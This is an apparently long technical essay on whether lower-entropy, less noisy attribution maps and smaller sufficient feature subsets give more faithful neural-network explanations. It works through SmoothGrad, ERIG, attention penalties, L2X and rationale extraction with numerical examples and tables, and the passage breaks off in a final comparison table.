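Attribution maps for images often look grainy, with high scores scattered over pixels that have no obvious connection to the prediction. Many researchers call these scattered scores noise and design methods to remove them. Their work suggests an argument for low entropy. Spurious scores spread an explanation's weight over irrelevant pixels, so removing them should concentrate the weight on the relevant ones. If so, reducing noise amounts to minimising entropy, and the lower-entropy map is more faithful, whether or not readers prefer simple maps.

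In an easy case, removing noise makes an attribution map both more concise and more faithful. Suppose a classifier relies equally on 4 of an image's 100 pixels, and a map gives each of those 4 a score of 10 and each of the other 96 a spurious score of 0.5. The map's entropy is 3.81 nats, the same as if the scores were spread equally over about 45 pixels. Setting the spurious scores to zero lowers the entropy to 1.39 nats, which corresponds to the 4 pixels the classifier uses.

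But this only works if the spurious scores are small and numerous. If the map instead has one spurious score of 400 on an irrelevant pixel, its entropy is 0.43 nats, and removing that score raises the entropy to 1.39. Deleting correct scores can also lower the entropy, as it did for the rent model. The argument also assumes that the scattered scores are spurious, which researchers dispute.

### SmoothGrad, RectGrad and the source of the grain

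The simplest attribution map for a neural network is the gradient of its score for the predicted class, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel's value. Software computes the gradient exactly, apart from rounding, so the noise in a gradient map is not measurement error.

SmoothGrad (2017) adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps. Its developers got the sharpest maps when the standard deviation of the noise was 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021). The procedure can introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain pixel values outside the valid range, such as darker than black, and reports that this "inherent noise" can make up as much as 12.62%.

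*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) describes several competing explanations for the noise. It may reflect what the model uses, because the scattered pixels really are crucial to the decision. It may instead be meaningless local variation in the gradient. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, so the gradient can jump between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad is meant to average out these jumps. The model's score may also have levelled off near the image, which gives important pixels small gradients. Kim and colleagues add their own hypothesis, that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features, which then pass through the ReLU units and produce nonzero gradients in unimportant regions.

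Kim and colleagues tested whether the noise in gradient maps is faithful to the model by covering the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a patch of random values. The patch could not help with classification, and test accuracy hardly changed. The gradient maps still gave the patch nonzero scores, which the researchers take as evidence that such maps can be unfaithful.

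This conclusion doesn't follow, because a patch that is useless for the task can still affect the network. A nonzero gradient on the patch means that the network's score would change if the patch changed slightly. In the version of the experiment where every image had the same patch, training gave the network no reason to ignore changes to it. The network may therefore have been sensitive to the patch, in which case the map was accurate. Kim and colleagues themselves caution that the result doesn't show that all noise is irrelevant.

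In another experiment, which tests the network more directly, they blanked out either object or background activity in the network's intermediate layers for 100 correctly classified images. Blanking out the object reduced the network's preference for the correct class more than blanking out the background did, so the network relied more on the object. They hypothesise that the network's filters still let background features through about as often as object features, but they support this by inspecting examples and leave measurement to later work.

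RectGrad changes how the gradient passes backwards through the network. Normally, the gradient passes through every active ReLU unit. RectGrad lets it through only if the unit's activation multiplied by the gradient arriving there exceeds a threshold, which the user sets at a percentile for each layer. For a photograph of a butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 produced maps that highlighted the butterfly and nearby flowers or grass, while percentiles above 95 left mainly the spots on its wings. The network and the prediction did not change, so how much the map shows depends partly on the user's choice of threshold.

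Kim and colleagues tested the maps by replacing the pixels that each method ranked as least important, retraining a network on the altered images and measuring the loss of accuracy. RectGrad had the lowest loss at 0.338, followed by DeepLift at 0.393. SmoothGrad (0.444) and the plain gradient (0.446) did no better than a random ranking (0.444). When they replaced the most important pixels instead, all the methods fell between 0.539 and 0.557. Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but the new network can learn from whatever information remains. The result therefore shows which pixels are useful for the task, and the original network may have relied on different ones.

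### Smoothing can describe a different function

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients over random changes to the input. Apart from sampling error, the result is the gradient of the network's output averaged over the same changes, so the map is accurate for a smoothed version of the network. Whether it is also faithful to the original network depends on what the reader wants to predict.

The one-input model f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line with a fine ripple added. At x = 0 its gradient is 6, while SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 gives almost exactly 1. If x increases by 0.01, the output rises by 0.058, which is close to the plain gradient's prediction of 0.06 and far from the smoothed gradient's 0.01. If x increases by 1, the output rises by 0.97, which is close to the smoothed gradient's prediction of 1 and far from the plain gradient's 6. The ripple is a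 real property of the model, but it matters only for small changes in x.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the grain in gradient maps often reflects the network's real behaviour. ReLU networks have sharp transitions, and sometimes a single pixel can change their prediction. Their main theorem, stated informally, is that for data such as images, where neighbouring inputs are highly correlated, sharper changes in the network's output produce more fine detail in its gradient maps. They prove this by approximating networks with simpler mathematical objects called kernels, and they advise caution where that approximation is poor.

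They measure how fine a map's detail is by its expected frequency. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad gradations to variation from one pixel to the next. If S(ω) is the share of the map's power at spatial frequency ω, the expected frequency is ∫ ω S(ω) dω, the average frequency weighted by power. They first convert the map's scores to ranks so that the overall size of the gradient has no effect.

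Expected frequency, unlike the entropy of the scores, depends on where the scores are. A row of four pixels with scores (1, 1, 0, 0) has the same entropy as one with (1, 0, 1, 0), but the second row alternates faster and so has a higher expected frequency. Smoothing a map can raise its entropy, for example by spreading one high score over its neighbours, so a map that looks less noisy may have higher entropy.

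Mehrpanah and colleagues treat many explanation methods as taking the gradient of a surrogate f̃ instead of the network f. They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the two gradients, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖², integrated over the training data. The surrogate is usually inaccessible, so they estimate the gap from how much the method's expected frequency differs from the plain gradient's. The table gives their results, multiplied by 10,000. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, and guided backpropagation removes negative gradients as it works back to the image.

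| Method | Frequency, ReLU network | Gap, ReLU network | Frequency, smoothed network | Gap, smoothed network | Gap, ResNet50 | Gap, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
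| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| DeepLift | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

On the ReLU network, the three methods that produce the smoothest maps have by far the largest gaps. This is partly true by definition, because the estimated gap is the change in smoothness. A gap near zero is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because shifting a map sideways does not change its expected frequency. A map that highlighted the wrong part of the image could therefore have an estimated gap of zero. The table shows how much each method alters the texture of the gradient map, and the theorem gives a reason to think some of the lost texture described the network.

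The smoothed network in the table has the same design as the original but uses a rounded version of ReLU, (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)), where a smaller β gives a smoother curve. With β at 0.9, its plain gradient has an expected frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's 0.286 on the original network. The map is less noisy because the network itself changes less abruptly. SmoothGrad's gap falls from 0.104 to 0.005 because little fine detail is left to remove.

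In their main experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy so that the networks were comparable. This was only 60% for the image set used in the table. When they removed this cap, the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy than the ReLU network. The predicted drop in expected frequency also didn't appear in vision transformers, where it was slightly higher with a smooth activation function (0.248) than with ReLU (0.239). They suggest this may be because transformers don't fit the approximation behind their theorem.

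### A method that maximises entropy and produces low-entropy maps

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, reduce noise by maximising entropy. Their method, ERIG, makes the weights as even as it can at each stage of the calculation, yet its finished maps have the lowest entropy of the six methods they compared.

Like integrated gradients, ERIG moves in small steps from a baseline, here a black image, to the image it is explaining. At each step the network's output changes by δf, and ERIG divides this change among the pixels using weights that add up to 1. A pixel's final score is the sum of its shares across all steps. Integrated gradients corresponds roughly to weights proportional to each pixel's gradient gᵢ, while IDGI, which predates ERIG, uses weights proportional to gᵢ².

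ERIG's weights maximise the entropy −Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ under two conditions. They must add up to 1, and the average squared gradient under the weights, Σ wᵢgᵢ², must be at least some value γ. Myana and colleagues use squared gradients because a small random change to pixel i changes the output with a variance proportional to gᵢ². Without the condition on γ, equal weights would win. With it, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for each pixel,

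1 + ln wᵢ − α − λgᵢ² = 0,

where α and λ are the multipliers for the two conditions. It follows that wᵢ is proportional to exp(λgᵢ²). Making the weights add up to 1 and writing τ for 1/λ gives

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ).

This formula is called a softmax, and τ is its temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one puts most of the weight on the largest gradients. In practice, Myana and colleagues choose τ directly and use the same value at every step.

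A three-pixel example shows how even weights can lead to a concentrated map. The path has a flat step, with gradients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and an output change of 0.1, and a steep step, with gradients of 1, 2 and 3 and an output change of 2. Their recommended temperature, 3, gives these results.

| Method | Weights, flat step | Weights, steep step | Shares in the finished map | Entropy of the finished map |
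|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 1.01 nats |
| IDGI | 0.07, 0.29, 0.64 | 0.07, 0.29, 0.64 | 0.07, 0.29, 0.64 | 0.83 nats |
| ERIG | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.06, 0.15, 0.79 | 0.07, 0.16, 0.77 | 0.67 nats |

On the flat step, ERIG's weights are almost equal, but there is little change in output to divide. Most of the change happens on the steep step, where the squared gradients are large compared with τ and the softmax exaggerates the differences between them. Myana and colleagues also found this on 100 real images, where ERIG's weights were the most even of any method's when the output was flat and about as concentrated as IDGI's when it was changing quickly.

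The concentration can misrepresent even a linear model. Let f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every input at 1 and a baseline of 0. Resetting the inputs to 0 one at a time lowers the output by 1, 2 and 3, and integrated gradients gives exactly those scores. IDGI gives 0.43, 1.71 and 3.86, and ERIG gives 0.33, 0.90 and 4.77. All three sets of scores add up to 6 and rank the inputs correctly, but ERIG's scores, which have the lowest entropy, are the furthest from the true effects. ERIG's shares also depend on the output's units. If the output is divided by 10, ERIG at the same temperature gives each input nearly a third of the total, while the shares under the other two methods don't change.

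Myana and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 on image networks. The maps' fidelity, measured by adding or removing pixels, and their overlap with the object in the picture both peaked at a temperature of around 3. The maps were much more sensitive to slight changes in the image below that temperature and became stable above it. Their measured noise continued to fall as the temperature rose past the peak.

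In the limit of very high temperature, every pixel gets the same score. The map is then blank, with no measurable noise and the highest possible entropy. Past a certain point, therefore, reducing noise with this method raises the entropy of the scores and removes information about the network. The argument that noise reduction is entropy minimisation does not even describe correctly how this method works.

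### Comparing entropy with fidelity, overlap and noise

Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with five other methods on ImageNet photographs. The table combines their results for two networks and lists the methods in order of entropy. Insertion restores the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the rise in the network's confidence, so higher is better. Deletion removes those pixels first, so lower is better. Overlap compares the highlighted area with an outline of the object, and a perfect match scores 1. A higher noise score means less measured noise. Of the two remaining variants of integrated gradients, one blurs the image progressively and the other chooses a path that avoids large gradients.

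| Network and method | Entropy | Insertion | Deletion | Overlap | Noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101: ERIG | 0.875 | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 16.8 |
| ResNet101: IDGI | 0.891 | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| ResNet101: SmoothGrad | 0.997 | 0.183 | 0.514 | 0.129 | 10.1 |
| ResNet101: integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 6.6 |
| ResNet101: blurred path | 0.998 | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.064 | 6.6 |
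| ResNet101: guided path | 0.998 | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 8.0 |
| ViT-Base: ERIG | 0.823 | 0.693 | 0.490 | 0.120 | 19.3 |
| ViT-Base: IDGI | 0.921 | 0.692 | 0.494 | 0.007 | 10.2 |
| ViT-Base: SmoothGrad | 0.998 | 0.367 | 0.798 | 0.115 | 9.3 |
| ViT-Base: integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.535 | 0.649 | 0.054 | 7.2 |
| ViT-Base: blurred path | 0.998 | 0.569 | 0.654 | 0.066 | 8.0 |
| ViT-Base: guided path | 0.998 | 0.493 | 0.795 | 0.037 | 8.0 |

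The two methods with the lowest entropy do best on insertion and deletion for both networks, which seems to support concise maps. SmoothGrad has the third-lowest entropy and the worst insertion score, but its entropy rank means little because the four methods with the highest entropy, including SmoothGrad, differ by only about 0.001. The insertion pattern also has an exception among the other four networks. On MobileNetV4, the guided-path method beat IDGI by 0.356 to 0.283 despite having the highest entropy of all.

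These entropies are not directly comparable with those of raw scores. Myana and colleagues first convert each map to a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels, then calculate each pixel's share of the total brightness and divide the entropy of these shares by its maximum. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, ERIG's 0.875 corresponds to about 13,000 pixels with equal shares, so the explanation is not short.

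Histogram entropy, another of their measures, records how varied a map's brightness levels are. It doesn't reliably measure conciseness, because it is zero for a map in which every pixel has the same score, although that map spreads its weight as widely as possible. SmoothGrad ranks very differently on this measure, with the highest entropy of the six methods on both networks. If higher entropy meant a less concise map, SmoothGrad's poor insertion score would fit the idea that less concise maps are less faithful. Entropy and the Gini index also give different rankings here. By the Gini index, IDGI's maps are the most concentrated on five of the six networks, and ERIG's are in the middle.

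Comparing ERIG with IDGI comes closest to directly testing whether removing noise helps. On ResNet101, ERIG's noise score is 7.4 units better, a more than ten-million-fold difference in measured variance, but its insertion and deletion scores are slightly worse. Across all six networks and three fidelity measures, ERIG's average lead over the strongest alternative was only 0.44%. One reason ERIG and IDGI have similar fidelity scores is that both rank pixels by gᵢ² at every step, and these tests use only the final ranking. The tests could miss a real improvement in the sizes of the attribution scores, but they provide no evidence of one.

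The objection that Saifullah and colleagues raised about unusual inputs also applies to insertion and deletion. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of a bird that a network identified as a ptarmigan with a probability of 0.44. Replacing part of the bird with random values lowered the probability to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it further, to 0.16. Yi, Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to how unusual the altered image is.

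The FunnyBirds benchmark reduces this problem by removing whole body parts from computer-generated birds. One of its tests measures how closely a method's ranking of the parts matches how far the network's score falls when each is removed. SmoothGrad was the worst method on insertion for every ImageNet network, but on this test it came first on two of the three FunnyBirds networks, with 0.709 and 0.780 against ERIG's 0.698 and 0.766.

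The strongest support for ERIG's noise reduction comes from another FunnyBirds test, which penalises a map for highlighting parts whose removal changes the network's score by less than 5%. ERIG scored 0.872, 0.978 and 0.924 on the three networks, compared with 0.788, 0.949 and 0.871 for IDGI. ERIG seems to have removed weight from parts that had little effect on the networks' scores.

### Overlap with the object

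A concentrated attribution map can highlight the wrong place, at least by human standards. IDGI's maps are concentrated but have the lowest overlap with the object on all six ImageNet networks. Myana and colleagues attribute this to a few isolated pixels with extremely high scores, and they conclude that a map can be concentrated without noise having been removed. ERIG has the highest overlap of the six methods on all six networks, which they take as a sign that it removes noise rather than evidence.

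However, overlap with a hand-drawn outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network may recognise a boat partly by the water around it. IDGI's low overlap alone therefore doesn't show that its maps misdescribe the network, especially since IDGI does as well as ERIG on insertion and deletion tests.

A cleaner map can be less faithful, as results from a variant of ERIG show. The variant multiplies each pixel's weight by the sign of its gradient, so contributions that change direction along the path cancel out. On ResNet101, overlap rose from 0.162 to 0.251, but insertion fell from 0.489 to 0.311 and deletion worsened from 0.327 to 0.700. Overlap rose and fidelity fell on all six networks. Myana and colleagues suggest that objects push the network's score in a more consistent direction than backgrounds do. If so, cancellation removes background pixels even when the network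 responds to them, which would raise overlap but lower fidelity.

### Noise scores that depend on the size of the scores

To compute LINV-C, the noise score in the table, Myana and colleagues filter the map with a small filter that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. They estimate a noise variance σ² from the average squared response and report −log₁₀ σ². They argue that LINV-C measures noise more directly than entropy does, because scrambling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged but makes its LINV-C score much worse.

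The filter responds to fine detail whether or not the detail is correct. If a network uses a single pixel, the correct map has one high value surrounded by zeros, and the filter picks that up as noise. A blank map gets a perfect score. The measure therefore penalises the fine variation that Mehrpanah and colleagues regard as possible evidence of the network's behaviour. Myana and colleagues say that noise and stability alone don't guarantee faithfulness, and they recommend using the score alongside fidelity and overlap.

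The noise score also depends on the scale of the map. Dividing every pixel's attribution by 1,000 doesn't change how the map looks once it is rescaled for display, but it divides the variance by a million and raises the noise score by 6. ERIG leads the next-best method on ImageNet by 6.7 to 10.5. Scale could account for much of this lead, because near-equal weights divide the output among tens of thousands of pixels and leave each with a tiny attribution.

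Two of the three stability measures can make a map look more stable simply because its values are small. Maximum sensitivity is the largest absolute change in the map when the image changes slightly, and the local Lipschitz constant divides that by the size of the change to the image. Only relative input stability also divides by the size of the map. On ResNet101, ERIG is about 116 times more stable than IDGI by maximum sensitivity and about 17 times more stable by relative input stability, so it is still more stable after correcting for scale.

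On one network trained to recognise breeds of cats and dogs, the advantage disappeared. ERIG had the best maximum sensitivity of the six methods (0.0064, against 0.0105 for IDGI) and a noise score nearly 8 units above IDGI's. But it had the worst relative stability, at 26.0 against 10.2 for ordinary integrated gradients. Its attribution scores were small, so they changed little in absolute terms but a great deal relative to their size.

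The evidence that the noise score tracks stability has the same limitation. Across 36 combinations of network and method, the score's rank correlation was between 0.91 and 0.93 with the two scale-dependent stability measures, but only 0.52 to 0.55 with the relative measure. Without ERIG, the correlation with the relative measure fell to between 0.17 and 0.23.

A more stable map is not necessarily more faithful. Myana and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an ERIG map can change when the image changes slightly. One part of the limit comes from changes in the network's output and does not depend on the temperature τ. The other comes from changes in the weights and is proportional to 1/τ. Raising the temperature therefore makes the map more stable, and equal weights never change, but they don't distinguish one pixel from another. If the network is sensitive to small changes in the image,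 a faithful map may have to change as well.

### Changing the model so that it attends to less

The smoothed ReLU networks had less noisy maps because the networks themselves were different, as were the adversarially trained networks that gave Chalasani and colleagues sparser attributions. In *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025) also change the network itself, in this case one that controls a team of simulated robots. Each agent receives messages from the whole team and combines them using attention weights that add up to 1. During training, they add the entropy of these weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss, so the agents are rewarded for doing the task but penalised for spreading their attention widely.

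They describe this as a form of denoising, because it encourages agents to ignore unhelpful messages. An agent counts as a member of its own neighbourhood, so it could also lower the entropy by attending only to itself. The task reward discourages this when cooperation is necessary. In one task, agents must avoid collisions but cannot sense each other directly.

In their theoretical argument, they treat the attention weights as an explanation of which agents matter. They measure how much this explanation differs from its complement, the graph left after removing the explanation. The measure is D = Σ |2α − 1|, where α is the attention on each link. Equal attention gives the lowest possible D and the highest possible entropy, and they conclude that lowering the entropy increases D.

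Attention with lower entropy does not always give a larger D. For one agent in a team of four, attention of (0.6, 0.13, 0.13, 0.13) has an entropy of 1.11 nats and contributes 2.4 to D. Attention of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a lower entropy, 0.69 nats, but contributes only 2, the same as equal attention. D rises above its minimum only if one link has more than half the attention. D is also calculated from the weights alone, so a larger D need not mean that the explanation fits the network's behaviour better. Kailas and colleagues hypothesise that a larger D does mean a better fit, and they test this by experiment.

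They trained networks with and without the entropy penalty on three tasks, with teams of three, four and five agents, and ran three explanation methods on each. They tested the explanations with versions of sufficiency, which keeps only the selected links, and comprehensiveness, which removes them.

The penalty helped most when the attention weights served as the explanation. These explanations became more faithful on every task and for every team size, and went from second best to best of the three methods. The results were mixed for GNNExplainer, which searches for the links that share the most information with the prediction. GraphMask looks for the smallest set of links that preserves the output. With the penalty, the links it kept came closer to reproducing the original output, but removing them changed the output less than before, because GraphMask had missed other links that mattered.

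Low attention entropy therefore made one kind of explanation more accurate without making the network easier to explain by every method. Most differences in task performance were small, but the average reward for four agents moving through a narrow passage fell from 44.5 to 32.1, although their success rate rose from 69% to 100%. The penalised network is also a new policy, so its attention weights may be a poor guide to the network it replaced, and its low entropy isn't evidence about what a deployed network has already done.

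## Learning the smallest part of an input that is enough for the prediction

An attribution map scores every feature, even when most scores are close to zero. Other methods return only part of the input. This part should be sufficient, meaning that the model gives the same prediction as long as those features keep their values. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) that researchers commonly assume a smaller sufficient subset is a better explanation.

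### Several correct subsets for one prediction

A sufficient reason is a subset of the input features that is enough for the model's prediction. Whether a subset is enough depends on what happens to the other features. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish three versions of sufficient reason.

- A baseline sufficient reason preserves the prediction when every other feature takes a fixed value, such as zero for a pixel or a mask symbol for a word.
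- A probabilistic sufficient reason preserves it with at least a stated probability when the other features take random values.
- A robust sufficient reason preserves it for every combination of values the other features can take within some range.

A sufficient reason is minimal, or irreducible, if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is minimum, or smallest, if no other sufficient reason has fewer features, which is not true of every irreducible reason.

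For example, a fire alarm might have four yes-or-no sensors, for smoke, heat, carbon monoxide and flicker. The alarm sounds if it detects smoke and heat, or smoke and carbon monoxide, or heat, carbon monoxide and flicker together. When all four sensors read yes, there are three irreducible reasons for the alarm: {smoke, heat}, {smoke, carbon monoxide} and {heat, carbon monoxide, flicker}. Each omits at least one sensor that the alarm uses.

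Someone who knows only the reason {smoke, heat} can predict that the alarm will keep sounding if the carbon monoxide clears. They might wrongly expect it to stop if the heat reading disappears, although smoke and carbon monoxide would keep it going. They also couldn't distinguish this alarm from a simpler one that responds only to smoke and heat together.

The standard search starts with all the features, tries to release each one in turn, and keeps those it cannot release. If it tries smoke first, it ends with {heat, carbon monoxide, flicker}, which is irreducible but not the smallest. If it tries flicker and then carbon monoxide, it ends with {smoke, heat}. The length of the explanation therefore depends partly on the order in which the search tries the features.

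*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) instead proposes summarising all the irreducible reasons by scoring each feature by the share of them that contain it. Smoke, heat and carbon monoxide would each score ⅔ and flicker ⅓. Every sensor now appears in the explanation, but the scores no longer show which combinations are enough. The paper also points out that formal methods check every combination of feature values, including some that never occur in practice.

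### Why the smallest subset is hard to find

Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that the baseline version of finding a smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The other versions are probably harder. The robust version is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, because an algorithm must choose a subset of features and check it against every possible value of the others. The probabilistic version is NPᴾᴾ-hard.

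Approximating the smallest reason is also hard. For an input with n features, it is NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic reason guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1−c) of the smallest, for any c above zero. Returning the whole input is already within a factor of n, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee little better in the worst case. For robust reasons, guaranteeing a factor of n^(½−c) is Σ₂ᴾ-hard.

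These results don't establish how well heuristics do on typical inputs. An irreducible robust reason is easier to find than the shortest one, since it takes only one check per feature, although each check can be slow. So in practice, methods return subsets that are short by the criterion their search uses, but rarely the shortest possible.

### Selectors and information bottlenecks

Searching separately for each input takes time. L2X, the method introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2018), instead trains a network called a selector, which can then choose features for any new input in a single step. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives its objective as

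maximise I(X_S; Y), with S containing exactly k features,

where X_S is the selected part of the input and Y is the model's output. I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. L2X thus fixes the length of the explanation and minimises the uncertainty left about the output.

Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so L2X trains a predictor alongside the selector to reproduce the model's output from only the selected features. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of log q(y | selected features), where q is the probability the predictor gives to the output y. A related method, INVASE, lets the number of features vary and subtracts a penalty λ for each feature selected. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that L2X's objective measures mutual information only if the model gives the true probability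 of each label given the whole input and the predictor gives the true probability given the selected features.

Information-bottleneck methods add noise to features instead of dropping them. They look for a noisy version Z of the input X that still leads to the right output but reveals as little as possible about X. The objective is to minimise

−I(Y; Z) + β I(X; Z),

where β is the price of each bit let through.

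Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, choose the amount of noise separately for each pixel. A pixel value x becomes √σ(α) x + √σ(−α) ε, where ε is random noise and σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^(−α)). A high α leaves the pixel almost clear, and a very negative α replaces it with noise. A network sets each α to minimise the classifier's error on the noisy image plus β times the average α. The method then estimates how many bits each pixel lets through and uses these estimates as the attribution map.

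The training objective uses the average α as a proxy for the number of bits. α is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and for a single pixel the number of bits always rises with α, but not at a constant rate. If pixel values followed a normal distribution with variance 1, a ratio of r would let through ½ log₂(1 + r) bits. Lowering r from 100 to 10 would save 1.6 bits, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 would save less than 0.01 bits. The objective rewards both changes equally because they lower α by the same amount, so it penalizes bits only approximately.

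To test the maps, Chen and colleagues started with an image of pure noise and restored the original pixel values in order of importance until the classifier reached a required level of confidence. This took less than 3% of the values with their maps, compared with at least 13% with those of other methods. This is good evidence that the selected values are enough for the classifier when the rest of the image is noise. But the comparison favours their method, because it was also trained to preserve the classifier's prediction on images that are mostly noise.

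### How a selector can encode the answer

A selector trained together with a predictor can reveal the answer through its choice of features, regardless of their values. Suppose every review in a collection begins with "The film", and half are positive. The selector reads the whole review but can show the predictor only one word. It can learn to show "The" for positive reviews and "film" for negative ones, and the predictor can learn this code. Together they classify every review correctly with a one-word explanation, although neither word indicates the reviewer's opinion.

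Penalising length encourages such codes, which signal the verdict through the choice of word. Selecting the words that express the verdict "not good" takes two words, while a code takes one. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that whenever the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a length penalty encodes the label this way, selecting at most one feature per input.

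A method that learns to select part of an input can encode the answer in which part it selects. When L2X was trained to select a single pixel from images of handwritten digits, its predictor identified the digit from that pixel with 96% accuracy. The pixel's brightness could not reveal so much, but its position could, because choosing one of 784 pixels can convey up to 9.6 bits and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3.

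Selectors can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging may be the best guide to the outcome. If the troponin result is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can give the predictor the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so the explanation never includes troponin. Jethani and colleagues prove that the preferred solution omits such features when the label depends on the input through a tree of decisions like this one.

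To detect encoding, they developed EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on inputs in which each feature has a 50% chance of being hidden. The masks are random, so they carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can learn only from the visible values. It would give a 50% chance that the review is positive if it were shown only "The" or "film" from the reviews above. A large fall in accuracy when EVAL-X replaces the selector's own predictor therefore suggests encoding. Their method REAL-X trains the selector with this kind of predictor from the start.

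Training a new predictor on the selected features would not be enough, because the new predictor could learn the same code. *Don't be fooled* (2023) raises this objection to tests that remove features and retrain the model. Kim and colleagues used this kind of test to compare RectGrad with other attribution methods.

EVAL-X can also miss explanations that encode the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways of constructing explanations for film reviews that use no information from the model except its predicted label. A scheme would have counted as detected if accuracy under EVAL-X fell by more than 10%. Neither was detected with explanations of 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and with longer explanations accuracy under EVAL-X reached 92.5%, the same as the ordinary accuracy. This is probably because an encoder can pick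 words that are typical of the label. EVAL-X checks whether the selected words predict the label in the data, which they may do even if the model never relied on them.

### Rationales that are partly noise

Rationale extraction applies the same idea to text. An extractor selects words from a document, and a predictor classifies the document using only those words. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The predictor never receives the unselected words, but the extractor does, so they can still influence the prediction by affecting which words it selects.

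Extractors usually learn to maximise the mutual information between the selected words and the label. Liu and colleagues argue that this criterion barely penalises noise once the selection contains enough real evidence. A selection that is 80% relevant words and 20% random ones may already be enough for a correct prediction, so replacing the random words with relevant ones gains little.

Redundancy is one cause. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and each contains two phrases that independently point to the right label 90% of the time. Either phrase alone gives 0.53 bits of information about the label, but adding the other gives only 0.21 more. An extractor that has selected one phrase therefore gains much less by selecting the other, even though both are equally good evidence.

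Liu and colleagues tested this on beer reviews in which people had marked the words that describe aroma. They replaced some of the marked words with random words from the same review and gave the result to a trained predictor. Accuracy improved as the share of marked words kept rose, but more slowly once that share passed 60%.

One proposed method trains the extractor to choose words that produce a large internal representation in the predictor, because networks tend to respond more strongly to inputs they have learned to use. Both this method and the standard one selected about 15% of each review. With the proposed method, the share of selected words that people had also marked rose from 75.0% to 81.9% for reviews of a beer's appearance, and from 67.0% to 70.2% for aroma. Explanations of the same length can therefore contain different amounts of irrelevant text. However, agreement with human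 markings measures plausibility, and this kind of extractor is meant to explain how texts relate to labels, not how a particular existing model works.

### Training a network to select its own sufficient subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur make the explanation part of the model. In sufficient subset training (SST), a network outputs a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input again with the unselected features altered, and the loss is

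L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card.

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, and L_faith penalises changes in the prediction when the unselected features change. L_card is the sum of the feature scores, so it favours small subsets. Without this term, the network could select the whole input, which is always sufficient.

The table compares SST with three methods that explain ordinary networks after training. Each cell gives the average subset size as a percentage of the input, followed by faithfulness. Faithfulness is the percentage of test images for which an attack found no small change to the unselected pixels that altered the prediction.

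| Method | Handwritten digits | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 2.35 / 98.1 | 0.87 / 84.6 | 0.15 / 77.3 |
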